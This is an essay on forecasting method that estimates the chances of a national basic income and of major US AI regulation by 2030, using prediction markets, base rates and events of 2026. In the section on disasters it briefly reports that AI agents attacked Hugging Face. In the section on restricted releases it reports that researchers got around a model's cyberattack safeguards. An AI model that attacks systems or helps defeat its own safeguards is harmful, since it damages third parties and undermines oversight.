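The Metaculus forecast was 5% in late 2025, between the two base rates. It had been 6% in autumn 2024 and 4% a little later, when the mean was 7.1%, so a few people gave much higher numbers than the rest. Only four forecasters joined during the following year, and many of the 60 who contributed probably never returned to the question, so the forecast may be slow to reflect news.

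On casens's question about any country of at least a million people, 75 forecasters gave a 25% chance of adoption by February 2030 and a 75% chance by July 2051. The 25% is well above the 5%, but the question covers about 160 countries. The same method gives roughly 20% for the next three years if Mongolia counts as the one past case among them, and about 11% if it doesn't.

Prices on Manifold, where people trade with play money, are much higher and harder to interpret. Manifold's *Which country will be the first to adopt*, a market on the first country with a "true" basic income, closed as "Other", which fits the Marshall Islands because the market didn't list that country. A related market on a full national scheme by 2030 stood at 57%. Manifold's *Will any country implement an UBI (universal basic income) before 2040?* stood at 63%, although its rules require payments that cover all of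 an average person's basic living expenses. A trader in that market doubted that $800 a year was enough in the Marshall Islands. Much of the 63% may reflect expectations about how a moderator will rule on this existing program.

In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *When will USA have UBI?* gave a 14% chance of a US basic income between 2025 and 2029. Metaculus gives a 5% chance that at least one country on its list will adopt a basic income. The list includes the United States, so this forecast implies a US chance of at most 5%. The Manifold market had few traders, and its rules set no minimum payment, so a small yearly dividend could count.

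### Breaking the event into steps

Another way to estimate the probability is to list what would have to happen and multiply. Each step gets a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. These figures are illustrative and cover one route to adoption in at least one of the 30 countries:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| AI causes heavy job losses in one of the countries by 2028 | 15% |
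| A party that can win power there demands a basic income | 50% |
| The legislature passes a law | 20% |
| The legislature also provides the money | 70% |
| The first payments go out before 2030 | 50% |

The product is about 0.5%. The Metaculus title uses the word "enact", so if a law alone is enough, the last two steps are unnecessary and the probability is 1.5%. Including steps that the question doesn't require makes the forecast too low.

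A more common mistake is to estimate each step on its own, as if the others had no bearing on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe jobs crisis. In a crisis, political demand, a law, funding and payment each have a 70% chance, and without one, each has a 10% chance. The average chance of each step is then 16%. Multiplying four averages gives:

0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.07%

The correct method works out the two situations separately:

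0.1 × 0.7^4 + 0.9 × 0.1^4 ≈ 2.4%

The estimated probability is 37 times higher because a crisis makes every step more likely at once. People who say that basic income needs four unlikely things to go right often overlook this.

The list also leaves out other routes to adoption. Neither Mongolia nor the Marshall Islands went through its first step. A government could share out an unexpected windfall, or a legislature could slowly extend a universal child benefit and a universal pension until they covered people of all ages. If a forecaster gives the windfall route 1% and the gradual route 0.5%, the total rises from 1.5% to about 3%.

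### The link to AGI

Many people expect a basic income only if AI takes over most work, so their forecast depends on their forecast for AGI. In July 2026 the 181 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* put the chance at 25%. Suppose there is a 45% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which lies between the two readings of "by 2030" for Metaculus's "general" question, and a 3% chance of a basic income by 2035 without it:

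0.45 × 25% + 0.55 × 3% ≈ 13%

The sum is approximate. The 25% covers the five years after AGI, so if AGI arrives in 2028, it leaves out the two years after 2033 that the total should include. The 3% has to cover worlds where AGI arrives in 2031 or 2032 and a basic income quickly follows, so it is probably too low. *Five Years After AGI* (2024), the Metaculus series that includes the question, also assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction. This has little effect on the sum, because Metaculus forecasters give extinction within five years a 1% chance.

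The threshold is a bigger problem, because the question's title specifies no country or amount. The Marshall Islands was already paying its citizens in July 2026 and planned to continue for two decades, so people who answered 25% must have had something larger in mind. A forecaster who applies the 25% figure to the 30 countries has to assume that the question's full rules cover the same countries and kind of payment.

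The forecast has also jumped around. It was 30% in the autumn of 2024 and 16% soon afterwards, then 35% in March 2026 on the copy that Longterm Wiki stored. This table repeats the sum, keeping 3% for worlds without AGI by 2030:

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | If 16% follows AGI | If 25% does | If 35% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (roughly LEAP's experts) | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 21% (central estimate for LEAP's definition) | 6% | 8% | 10% |
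| 45% (roughly Metaculus "general") | 9% | 13% | 17% |

The rows also use different definitions of AGI, and only LEAP's limits the cost. A system that meets LEAP's definition is therefore more likely to replace many workers, which makes basic income more likely to follow. Using that definition would raise the figures in the first two rows.

### What a basic income would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults, and its federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or more than 60% of that revenue. Paying every adult $5,000 a year would cost $1.35 trillion.

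Supporters reply, correctly, that this gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would pay some of the money back in tax. If a flat tax funds the whole scheme, its rate is the payment divided by average taxable income per adult. With an average of $60,000, a $12,000 payment needs a 20% tax. Someone who earns $60,000 would pay $12,000 and receive $12,000, so they would break even. Someone who earns $20,000 would gain $8,000, and someone who earns $150,000 would lose $18,000. The net transfer is much less than $3.2 trillion, but a legislature would still have to pass a 20-point tax rise that most high earners would oppose.

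The choice of tax also matters. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) modelled the world economy in 17 regions, with automation running ten times faster than usual, and added a permanent US basic income of $5,000 a year. With an income or consumption tax, the bottom 76% of earners were considerably better off, the rest were worse off, and GDP in 2050 was 2% to 3% lower. When only one country imposed a corporate tax, businesses moved abroad and every group lost. The people most likely to call for a basic income after an AI boom will want AI companies to pay for it, which in this model works badly unless other countries tax companies too.

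Cost is a good explanation for why so few countries have adopted a basic income. A forecaster who starts from the number of past adoptions has therefore already accounted for cost, and lowering the estimate because of it would count it twice.

### Why good pilots say little about adoption

The largest recent American trial, the OpenResearch Unconditional Cash Study, paid about 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, according to Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some of the gains in wellbeing faded after the first year.

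Both sides can use these results. Working an hour or so less a week is far from the collapse in work that opponents predict, but a national scheme would repeat that reduction across millions of people and would need higher taxes, which could reduce work further. The trial could not test the effect of higher taxes because recipients paid no extra tax to fund it. They also knew the money would stop after three years, so few had reason to leave a career.

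Even a perfect trial would barely change the probability of adoption, because pilots are common and usually go fairly well. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly funded by Google, that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. In Malawi, the charity GiveDirectly is giving about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults. If the chance of seeing good pilot results is 95% when one of the 30 countries adopts a basic income before 2030 and 90% when none does, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06.

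Politicians who like the results also tend to propose something narrower than a universal basic income. In February 2026, Mayors for Guaranteed Income's *Guaranteed Income Policies Proposed at the State Level* reported more than 20 bills in 11 US states for statewide guaranteed income, and at least 65 similar bills in another 15. A Washington bill would pay $300 a month per child to 1,000 families, and a Maryland one would pay $1,000 a month to young people leaving foster care. None of the bills it describes would pay everyone. The UK government has backed a review that proposes a means-tested youth allowance with obligations attached, which BIEN's *Opinion* page criticises. In late 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 72% chance that an EU country would introduce a guaranteed minimum income before 2041, far higher than any forecast there for a universal payment.

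### Votes and emergencies

Voters have rejected basic income when they have voted on it directly. In 2016, about 77% of Swiss voters rejected it. In 2024, a similar share of Oregon voters rejected a much smaller payment of about $1,600 a year to every resident, even though a tax on large companies would have funded it.

Surveys show more support for basic income than votes do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that the American public supports both targeted help and broad measures, including basic income. Among economists, 37.4% supported a basic income and 71.8% supported retraining workers for AI. Votes are the better guide to what would happen to a real bill, because they follow months of campaigning about the taxes, while a survey can ask about the payment alone.

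The pandemic is the best evidence that a basic income could be adopted quickly. In March 2020 the US Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult, and the first money arrived in April. A proposal like this would normally have taken years of argument, but it took a few weeks. Another emergency could have the same effect, so the usual slowness of legislation is not enough to rule out a basic income by 2030.

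But Congress approved only two more rounds of emergency payments, and in 2021 it let monthly payments to parents lapse after six months. Taiwan has gone further but has not made its payments permanent. It paid every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025, and *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent* (Prochazka, 2026) describes an opposition bill for a third round and another that would make the payments automatic. A crisis greatly raises the chance of a one-off payment to everyone, but it has a much smaller effect on the chance of a basic income, which requires regular payments that continue after the crisis.

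### Jobs and AI dividends

Most stories about AI and basic income begin with large job losses, which have not happened and which few forecasters expect before 2030. The median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has US employment up 1% by 2027, then down 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. In 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024) put the chance at 1%. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

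These medians can hide a scenario with heavy job losses. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the share of Americans in work five years after AGI is 39.7%, down a third from about 60% now. A small median decline by 2035 is consistent with this forecast if, for example, there is a 40% chance of AGI and heavy job losses by then and a 60% chance of neither. Most of the probability of a basic income would then lie in that 40%, and a forecaster who reads only the median would miss it.

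The other route, sharing the proceeds of an AI boom, became much more prominent in 2026. Taiwan's president has included NT$235.7 billion in the proposed 2027 budget for another payment of NT$10,000 per person, and calls it an AI dividend. The basic income campaigner Santens (2026) reports in the August *ITSA Newsletter* that chip revenue is paying for it. He also reports that James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Texas seat in the US Senate, campaigned for every citizen to own part of the AI companies. President Trump promised each adult $5,000 if Republicans kept Congress, according to Santens's September *ITSA Newsletter* (2026), but Democrats won both houses in November.

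A public fund that AI companies pay into would have to be enormous to support a basic income. If the fund could pay out at most 4% a year, the limit in the Marshall Islands, it would need $300,000 per recipient to pay each one $12,000 a year. For 270 million American adults, that comes to $81 trillion, about two-thirds of the world's annual output. Paying $800 a year would take $5.4 trillion, which is conceivable if AI companies continue to grow, but a dividend that small would count as a basic income only under a loosely worded forecasting question. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that, five years after AGI, an AI company will have had to honour a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary profits with the public.

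Voter demand for a share of the gains from AGI could also lead to policies other than a basic income. Trammell and Ho compare the many proposals for universal benefits after AGI, including basic income, and Benzell and Ye also modelled subsidised savings accounts for young workers. Each alternative lowers the probability that the legislature responds to this demand by passing a basic income.

### What would justify 1%, 5% or 20%

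Little of this evidence is both new and strong. These are rough likelihood ratios for the 30 countries:

| Evidence | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No government on the list has a basic income bill close to passing | 0.5 | With three years left, about half of the worlds with an adoption would probably have one by now |
| Employment is near normal | 0.8 | Adoption through job losses would probably follow earlier signs |
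| Prominent politicians promise AI dividends | 1.6 | More likely where a universal payment is on its way, but common anyway |
| Pilots go well | 1.06 | They go well almost everywhere |

Together, these pieces of evidence multiply the odds of adoption by about 0.7. This lowers a starting estimate of 3.7% to about 2.5%, and one of 11% to about 8%. Metaculus's 5% is within that range and is reasonable.

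An estimate of 1% is right if the question requires payments large enough to live on. If nothing has changed by the end of 2028, 1% will also be right for a looser question, because only 30 country-years will remain and the worldwide base rate will have fallen to about 1.2%.

Raising the estimate from 4% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6. Such evidence could be a governing party with a majority introducing a bill that specifies its funding, or a sharp fall in employment in a large country followed by monthly emergency payments to everyone. Reaching 50% takes a ratio of about 24, for which a forecaster should want the bill to have passed at least one chamber, with funding agreed and enough time left for adoption. More pilots or another billionaire's endorsement should move the estimate by less than one percentage point.

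### Worldwide adoption

A basic income in every country is far less likely. If each of 195 governments independently had a 90% chance of adopting one, the chance of all 195 adopting one would be about one in 800 million. Even at 99% each, it would be only 14%. No government has close to a 90% chance by 2030, and some are at war or barely function.

The realistic route is therefore a single fund that pays people directly, without waiting for each government. Delivery is becoming easier. In the Marshall Islands, a cheque takes one to two weeks to reach a remote atoll, while a digital payment takes under ten seconds, according to BTC-ECHO. One dollar a day for everyone on Earth would cost about $3 trillion a year, or 2.5% of world output, which is affordable in principle. But the money would have to cross borders on an unprecedented scale. Malawi, for example, could not fund even this small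 income itself, because $365 is about half its annual output per person.

Forecasters don't seem to expect a worldwide basic income fund even after AGI. The median Metaculus forecast is that 6.47% of people will live in extreme poverty five years after AGI arrives. That is more than 500 million people, and even a modest worldwide payment would lift most of them out of extreme poverty. A probability above 0.1% for worldwide adoption by 2030 is hard to defend unless the large economies sign a treaty and fund the payments.

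## Evidence for and against major AI regulation

Governments have already regulated AI several times, whereas basic income has almost no precedents. The probability of "major AI regulation" can therefore be 100% or close to zero, depending on the place, the deadline and the kind of law.

| Event | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some government has a broad AI law | 100% | The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 |
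| A US state requires outside audits of the most capable AI models | 100% | Illinois passed such a law in 2026 |
| Congress has passed a law that covers AI-made content | 100% | The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in 2025 |
| Congress requires AI developers to run safety tests and report incidents by the end of 2026 | Under 1% | No such bill was close to passing in early December |
| Congress bans the development of superintelligent AI by the end of 2030 | About 1% | Most members of either party have not backed a ban |

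The Illinois act, S.B. 315, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models (the most capable ones), according to ML Strategies (2026). The EU's act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, with possible fines for those that fail to do so. Whether a law of that kind will be enacted is therefore already settled for the EU but highly uncertain for the United States.

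### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The tracker is selective, and Congress has also passed laws that direct the government's own work on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organises federal research, became law in January 2021 as part of that year's defence act. Later defence acts added rules on what the Pentagon may buy and use.

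None of these laws limits how a company trains or releases a model. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

Presidents have acted more often than Congress, but their orders are easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump asked companies by executive order to give the government new models up to 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary.

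### Two poor base rates

Members of Congress introduced roughly 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and about 270 (1.7%) became law. States pass a larger share of their bills. They enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

These rates apply to single bills, while a forecaster wants the chance that at least one qualifying bill passes. If Congress considers ten qualifying bills, each with an independent 1.7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one becomes law is 16%. With forty bills, it is 50%. But AI bills are far from independent, because they compete for the same hearings and votes, and sponsors often merge them. Congress also passes many bills by copying their text into a larger one, and the 1.7% rate does not include these.

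Counting whole Congresses avoids the problem of counting bills. Each Congress lasts two years, and two have sat since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If neither passed a qualifying law, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1/(2 + 2), or 1/4, of doing so. Two Congresses will sit before the end of 2030, and the chance that at least one of them passes such a law is 2/5.

| Which Congresses count as trials | Record | Chance in 2027–28 | Chance by the end of 2030 |
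|---|---|---|---|
| Those since ChatGPT | 0 of 2 | 25% | 40% |
| Those since 2017, when members introduced an early bill devoted to AI | 0 of 5 | 14% | 25% |
| Those since the 1956 Dartmouth meeting | 0 of 35 | 3% | 5% |
| Those since ChatGPT, with the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a success | 1 of 2 | 50% | 70% |

The 1/4 estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two Congresses. If each Congress had a 50% chance of passing a safety law, two in a row would still fail to pass one 25% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, both would fail 90% of the time. Two Congresses without a law therefore favour the 5% chance over the 50% chance by a ratio of only 3.6. The Dartmouth row is also a poor guide, because nobody in the Congress of 1957 was trying to regulate AI. A range of 14% to 25% for 2027–28 is a sensible starting point.

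### The midterms and the president's signature

The best reason to raise that figure is the November 2026 election. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote, so Democrats would need only four Republican votes.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects them to find those four easily, because the defeat makes Republicans more willing to defy Trump. He predicts that a law that mandates testing and requires government approval for the most powerful models will pass in the first few months of 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) instead predicts hearings and narrow measures. It says comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident, partly because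 attention will soon turn to the 2028 presidential race.

Their disagreement is mostly about Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members. Congress has overridden about 7% of the vetoes returned to it since 1789. In January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of the defence act that contained the AI research law, a useful precedent for sponsors who plan to attach AI rules to a defence act. A president never signs a law passed over a veto, so a question should ask whether a bill "becomes law" rather than whether the president signs it.

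Trump has opposed binding safety rules, and in September he rejected new guardrails as a constraint that would help China, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). Later that month he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him calling it "morally binding". The text also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

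The accord could make a law easier to pass, because companies that already employ auditors have less reason to fight a requirement to do so. It could also make a law easier to avoid, because a president who can point to the accord has less reason to sign one. The first deadlines the companies agreed to, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), are 31 December 2026 for hiring outside auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls. If they miss those dates, the case for a law will be much easier to make.

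### State laws, lobbying and public opinion

The most advanced federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

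The bill could fail because of a dispute over pre-emption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want one set of national rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the administration has since tried to override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

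The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties in the areas it covers. In November Trahan proposed a version that overrides only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of the month. The change pleases Democrats, but it removes what industry and many Republicans most wanted in exchange for federal rules. The dispute makes a federal law less likely, but state laws partly offset this by putting pressure on companies to accept one.

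Lobbying is a weaker argument for a low probability of major regulation than it used to be. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million of midterm spending by groups opposed to strict regulation and $44.4 million by groups that favour it or campaign against the AI industry. Two of the latter groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Industry money had looked more effective in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary after heavy spending on both sides. Some developers now want a law as well. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

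Public opinion deserves less weight than advocates give it. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and in a Pew survey earlier in the year, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. Social Europe reports that a 2024 survey found majority support for an independent regulator in all 11 countries it covered. But voters can want a law without voting against politicians who fail to pass it. Large majorities of Americans have supported background checks on all gun sales for decades, and Congress has never required them. In an exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim, who wants strong legislation, concluded that AI did not decide votes outside some local contests.

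### An estimate for a US safety statute

Take a federal safety statute with mandatory testing, incident reports and fines, and a deadline of 31 December 2030. These are rough likelihood ratios for passage in 2027–28:

| Evidence | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic majorities that call AI a priority | 2 | Perhaps 60% of the worlds with a law would have such a Congress, and 30% of the others |
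| A president opposed to binding rules | 0.4 | Perhaps 24% of the worlds with a law, and 60% of the others |
| A detailed bill with sponsors from both parties | 1.5 | Laws usually start this way, but so do many failures |
| The dispute over pre-emption | 0.7 | It has already divided the bill's two authors |
| Weaker and less united industry opposition | 1.3 | Partly counted in the midterm result |
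| Public support | 1.1 | Common for bills that fail |

The combined likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the evidence for and against regulation almost balances. A forecaster who starts at 25% ends at 29%, and one who starts at 14% ends at 17%. As a check, a 55% chance that both chambers pass such a bill and a 45% chance that it then becomes law after reaching the president would give 25%.

A new president takes office in January 2029, with nearly two years left before the deadline. Suppose that, if nothing has passed by then, the chance in 2029–30 is 35% for the first forecaster and 25% for the second:

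0.29 + 0.71 × 35% ≈ 54%

0.17 + 0.83 × 25% ≈ 38%

The combined probability is close to even, although passage looks unlikely in either Congress alone. The estimate for the second Congress is the less certain of the two, because nobody knows who will be president or what AI will be able to do by then.

### Do disasters produce regulation?

Many people expect strong AI law only after a disaster, and they often cite American drug law as an example. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous solvent. The law at the time did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety. In 1962 it also required proof that drugs work, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe.

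In both cases, the disaster led Congress to pass a bill it already had. Supporters had been pushing the drug safety bill since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. The 1962 law's main requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety.

The argument looks weaker when the list starts from disasters instead of from laws:

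| Disaster | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Required evidence of drug safety the next year |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Required proof of effectiveness in 1962 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Passed an oil pollution law in 1990, after more than a decade of stalled bills |
| Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill, 2010 | Passed no comprehensive drilling safety law; the Interior Department changed its own rules |
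| Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012 | A bill to expand background checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short |
| Equifax data breach, 2017, affecting about 147 million people | Made credit freezes free, but passed no general data security law in the next five years |

Three of the six disasters led to a major law addressing their cause. The cases are hand-picked and famous, so this isn't a usable frequency, but it shows that a disaster doesn't make regulation certain. A law may fail because an agency already has the power to respond, as with Deepwater Horizon, or because opponents can keep the 41 senators needed to sustain a filibuster through a few months of public anger, as with Sandy Hook.

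The only AI incident to test this so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By early December Congress had passed no law in response. The attack killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a deadly incident. Several bills were ready at the time, including the FRONTIER Act and a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A worse incident would probably help whichever bill was furthest along, whether or not that bill addressed the cause.

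How much this adds to a forecast depends on how likely a disaster is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave of LEAP, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about 16% by 2031. If the chance of a safety statute by the end of 2030 is 70% with such an event and 42% without one:

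0.16 × 70% + 0.84 × 42% ≈ 46%

The possibility of a disaster adds only about four percentage points to the forecast, because a disaster that soon is unlikely. If one occurs, the forecaster should raise the probability of passage from 46% to about 70%, and an earlier disaster would make passage more likely. The drug safety law took less than a year to pass and the oil law about 17 months, so an incident in the autumn of 2030 would come too late.

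### Restricting a release without a new law

A government can also limit AI with powers it already has. In its ninth wave, LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The experts' figures imply that if there is no restriction by 2028, the chance of one by 2030 is 25/75, or one in three.

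Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They saw the EU's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026, as the earliest likely trigger. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' own restraint makes government orders unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after it is on sale.

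The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the US government came very close to settling the question:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations |
| 12 June | The government bars all foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic, which cannot sort users by nationality, shuts them off for everyone |
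| 26 June | OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 30 June | The government lifts its restrictions on Fable 5 |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The June order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon researchers reportedly prompted it by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. The order did not meet LEAP's criteria, because Anthropic had already released the models. It would have met them if it had arrived four days earlier. The criteria count only delays to a launch, although taking a product away from hundreds of millions of customers is a more drastic step.

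GPT-5.6 is a harder case because the government acted before the public release, but it did so by making a request, and OpenAI complied. A judge who looks at the effect might count this as major regulation, but one who requires a formal order would not. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch the case. *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, in The Indian Express, cites a report that the administration approved the wide launch after more testing and meetings with the company.

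The events of June should raise a forecast made before them, because the US government turned out to have both the will and the legal means to act within days. A likelihood ratio of 2 seems fair for this. The same events also support the forecasters who expected a later restriction. Companies now show the government their models in advance and delay them when asked, so a formal order may never be necessary, which justifies a ratio of about 0.7. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.4, which raises a 50% forecast to 58%.

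### Weaker laws and late enforcement

Lawmakers can also delay or weaken AI regulation after passing it. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed several of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The start dates moved from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The same amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

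Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a weaker one before the original took effect. A forecaster could have correctly given a high probability to Colorado passing a major AI law and still been wrong to expect companies to change anything because of it. Governments can also move toward regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier safety bill in 2024 but told state officials two years later to draw up new safety proposals.

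Even a law that survives takes time to enforce. The EU adopted its data protection regulation in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. The first large fine, €50 million against Google, came in January 2019, 33 months after adoption. On the same schedule, a US statute passed in mid-2028 would lead to its first large fine in early 2031. If the chance of a statute by the end of 2030 is 46%, and the chance of a fine by then is 15% given a statute, the chance of an enforced law by then is about 7%.

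Enforcement also needs an agency that can judge models independently. In June, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not released the text. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. A law that relied on the same staff could change little until a different administration enforced it.

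### What would justify 10%, 50% or 90%

A different event would settle each of the three versions of the AI regulation question below. A **narrow limit** is a federal law, in force by 31 December 2028, that forbids or restricts at least one way of training, using or selling AI models. A **safety statute** is the testing and reporting law, passed by 31 December 2030. A **blocked release** is a formal order by the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU, issued by 31 December 2030, that stops or limits a model's first public release on safety grounds.

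| Probability | Narrow limit | Safety statute | Blocked release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Congress spends 2027 on hearings, the next two defence acts contain no such clause, and child safety bills stall over pre-emption | Trump vetoes a bill and Congress sustains the veto, and the president elected in 2028 also opposes binding rules | Companies comply with every request, governments leave the final decision to them, and the EU does not use its powers |
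| 50% | One chamber passes a limit on chatbots for children with many Republican votes, but the White House is silent | Democrats control Congress, Trump remains opposed, and the 2028 race is open, as in December 2026 | Governments have the will and the legal means, but act through requests or after release |
| 90% | The limit is in the final text of a defence or spending act that both parties' leaders support | Both chambers have passed the same text and the president has promised to sign it | A law requires approval before release, regulators are enforcing it, and a developer has a model that has failed the tests |

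The narrow limit is the most likely of the three, at perhaps 60%, even though its deadline is two years earlier. National Law Review gives bipartisan measures such as children's online safety the best odds, and a single clause in a long bill would be enough. The chip export limits that both parties' House leaders want in the defence act would not count.

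## Asking experts for their probabilities

A forecaster who has chosen a base rate and weighed the evidence still has only one person's opinion. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities from several people who know the subject. Organisers ask for numbers because words can hide disagreement. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they said it had "a fair chance", which many readers would take to mean more than 30%.

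### An elicitation session, step by step

Collecting probabilities for AGI, under LEAP's strict definition, by the end of 2030 from six to twelve experts might take a day in one room or two weeks by email.

The organiser first chooses the experts, and reputation is a poor guide. In a 2011 study led by Mark Burgman, experts predicted how well they and their peers would do on questions with checkable answers. They largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings did not match the scores.

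A participant's field may also matter less than people assume. LEAP's first three waves included 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It is more useful to recruit people who would reason differently, such as an engineer who trains models and a manager who has tried to automate an office, than to fill a quota for each profession.

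Everyone then reads the same evidence file, which contains the exact question, the base rates, the main trends and the best arguments on each side. The file has a cut-off date because the evidence can change during a survey. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 8 May, near the end of the survey, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so people who answered after that could have been working from different facts than those who answered earlier.

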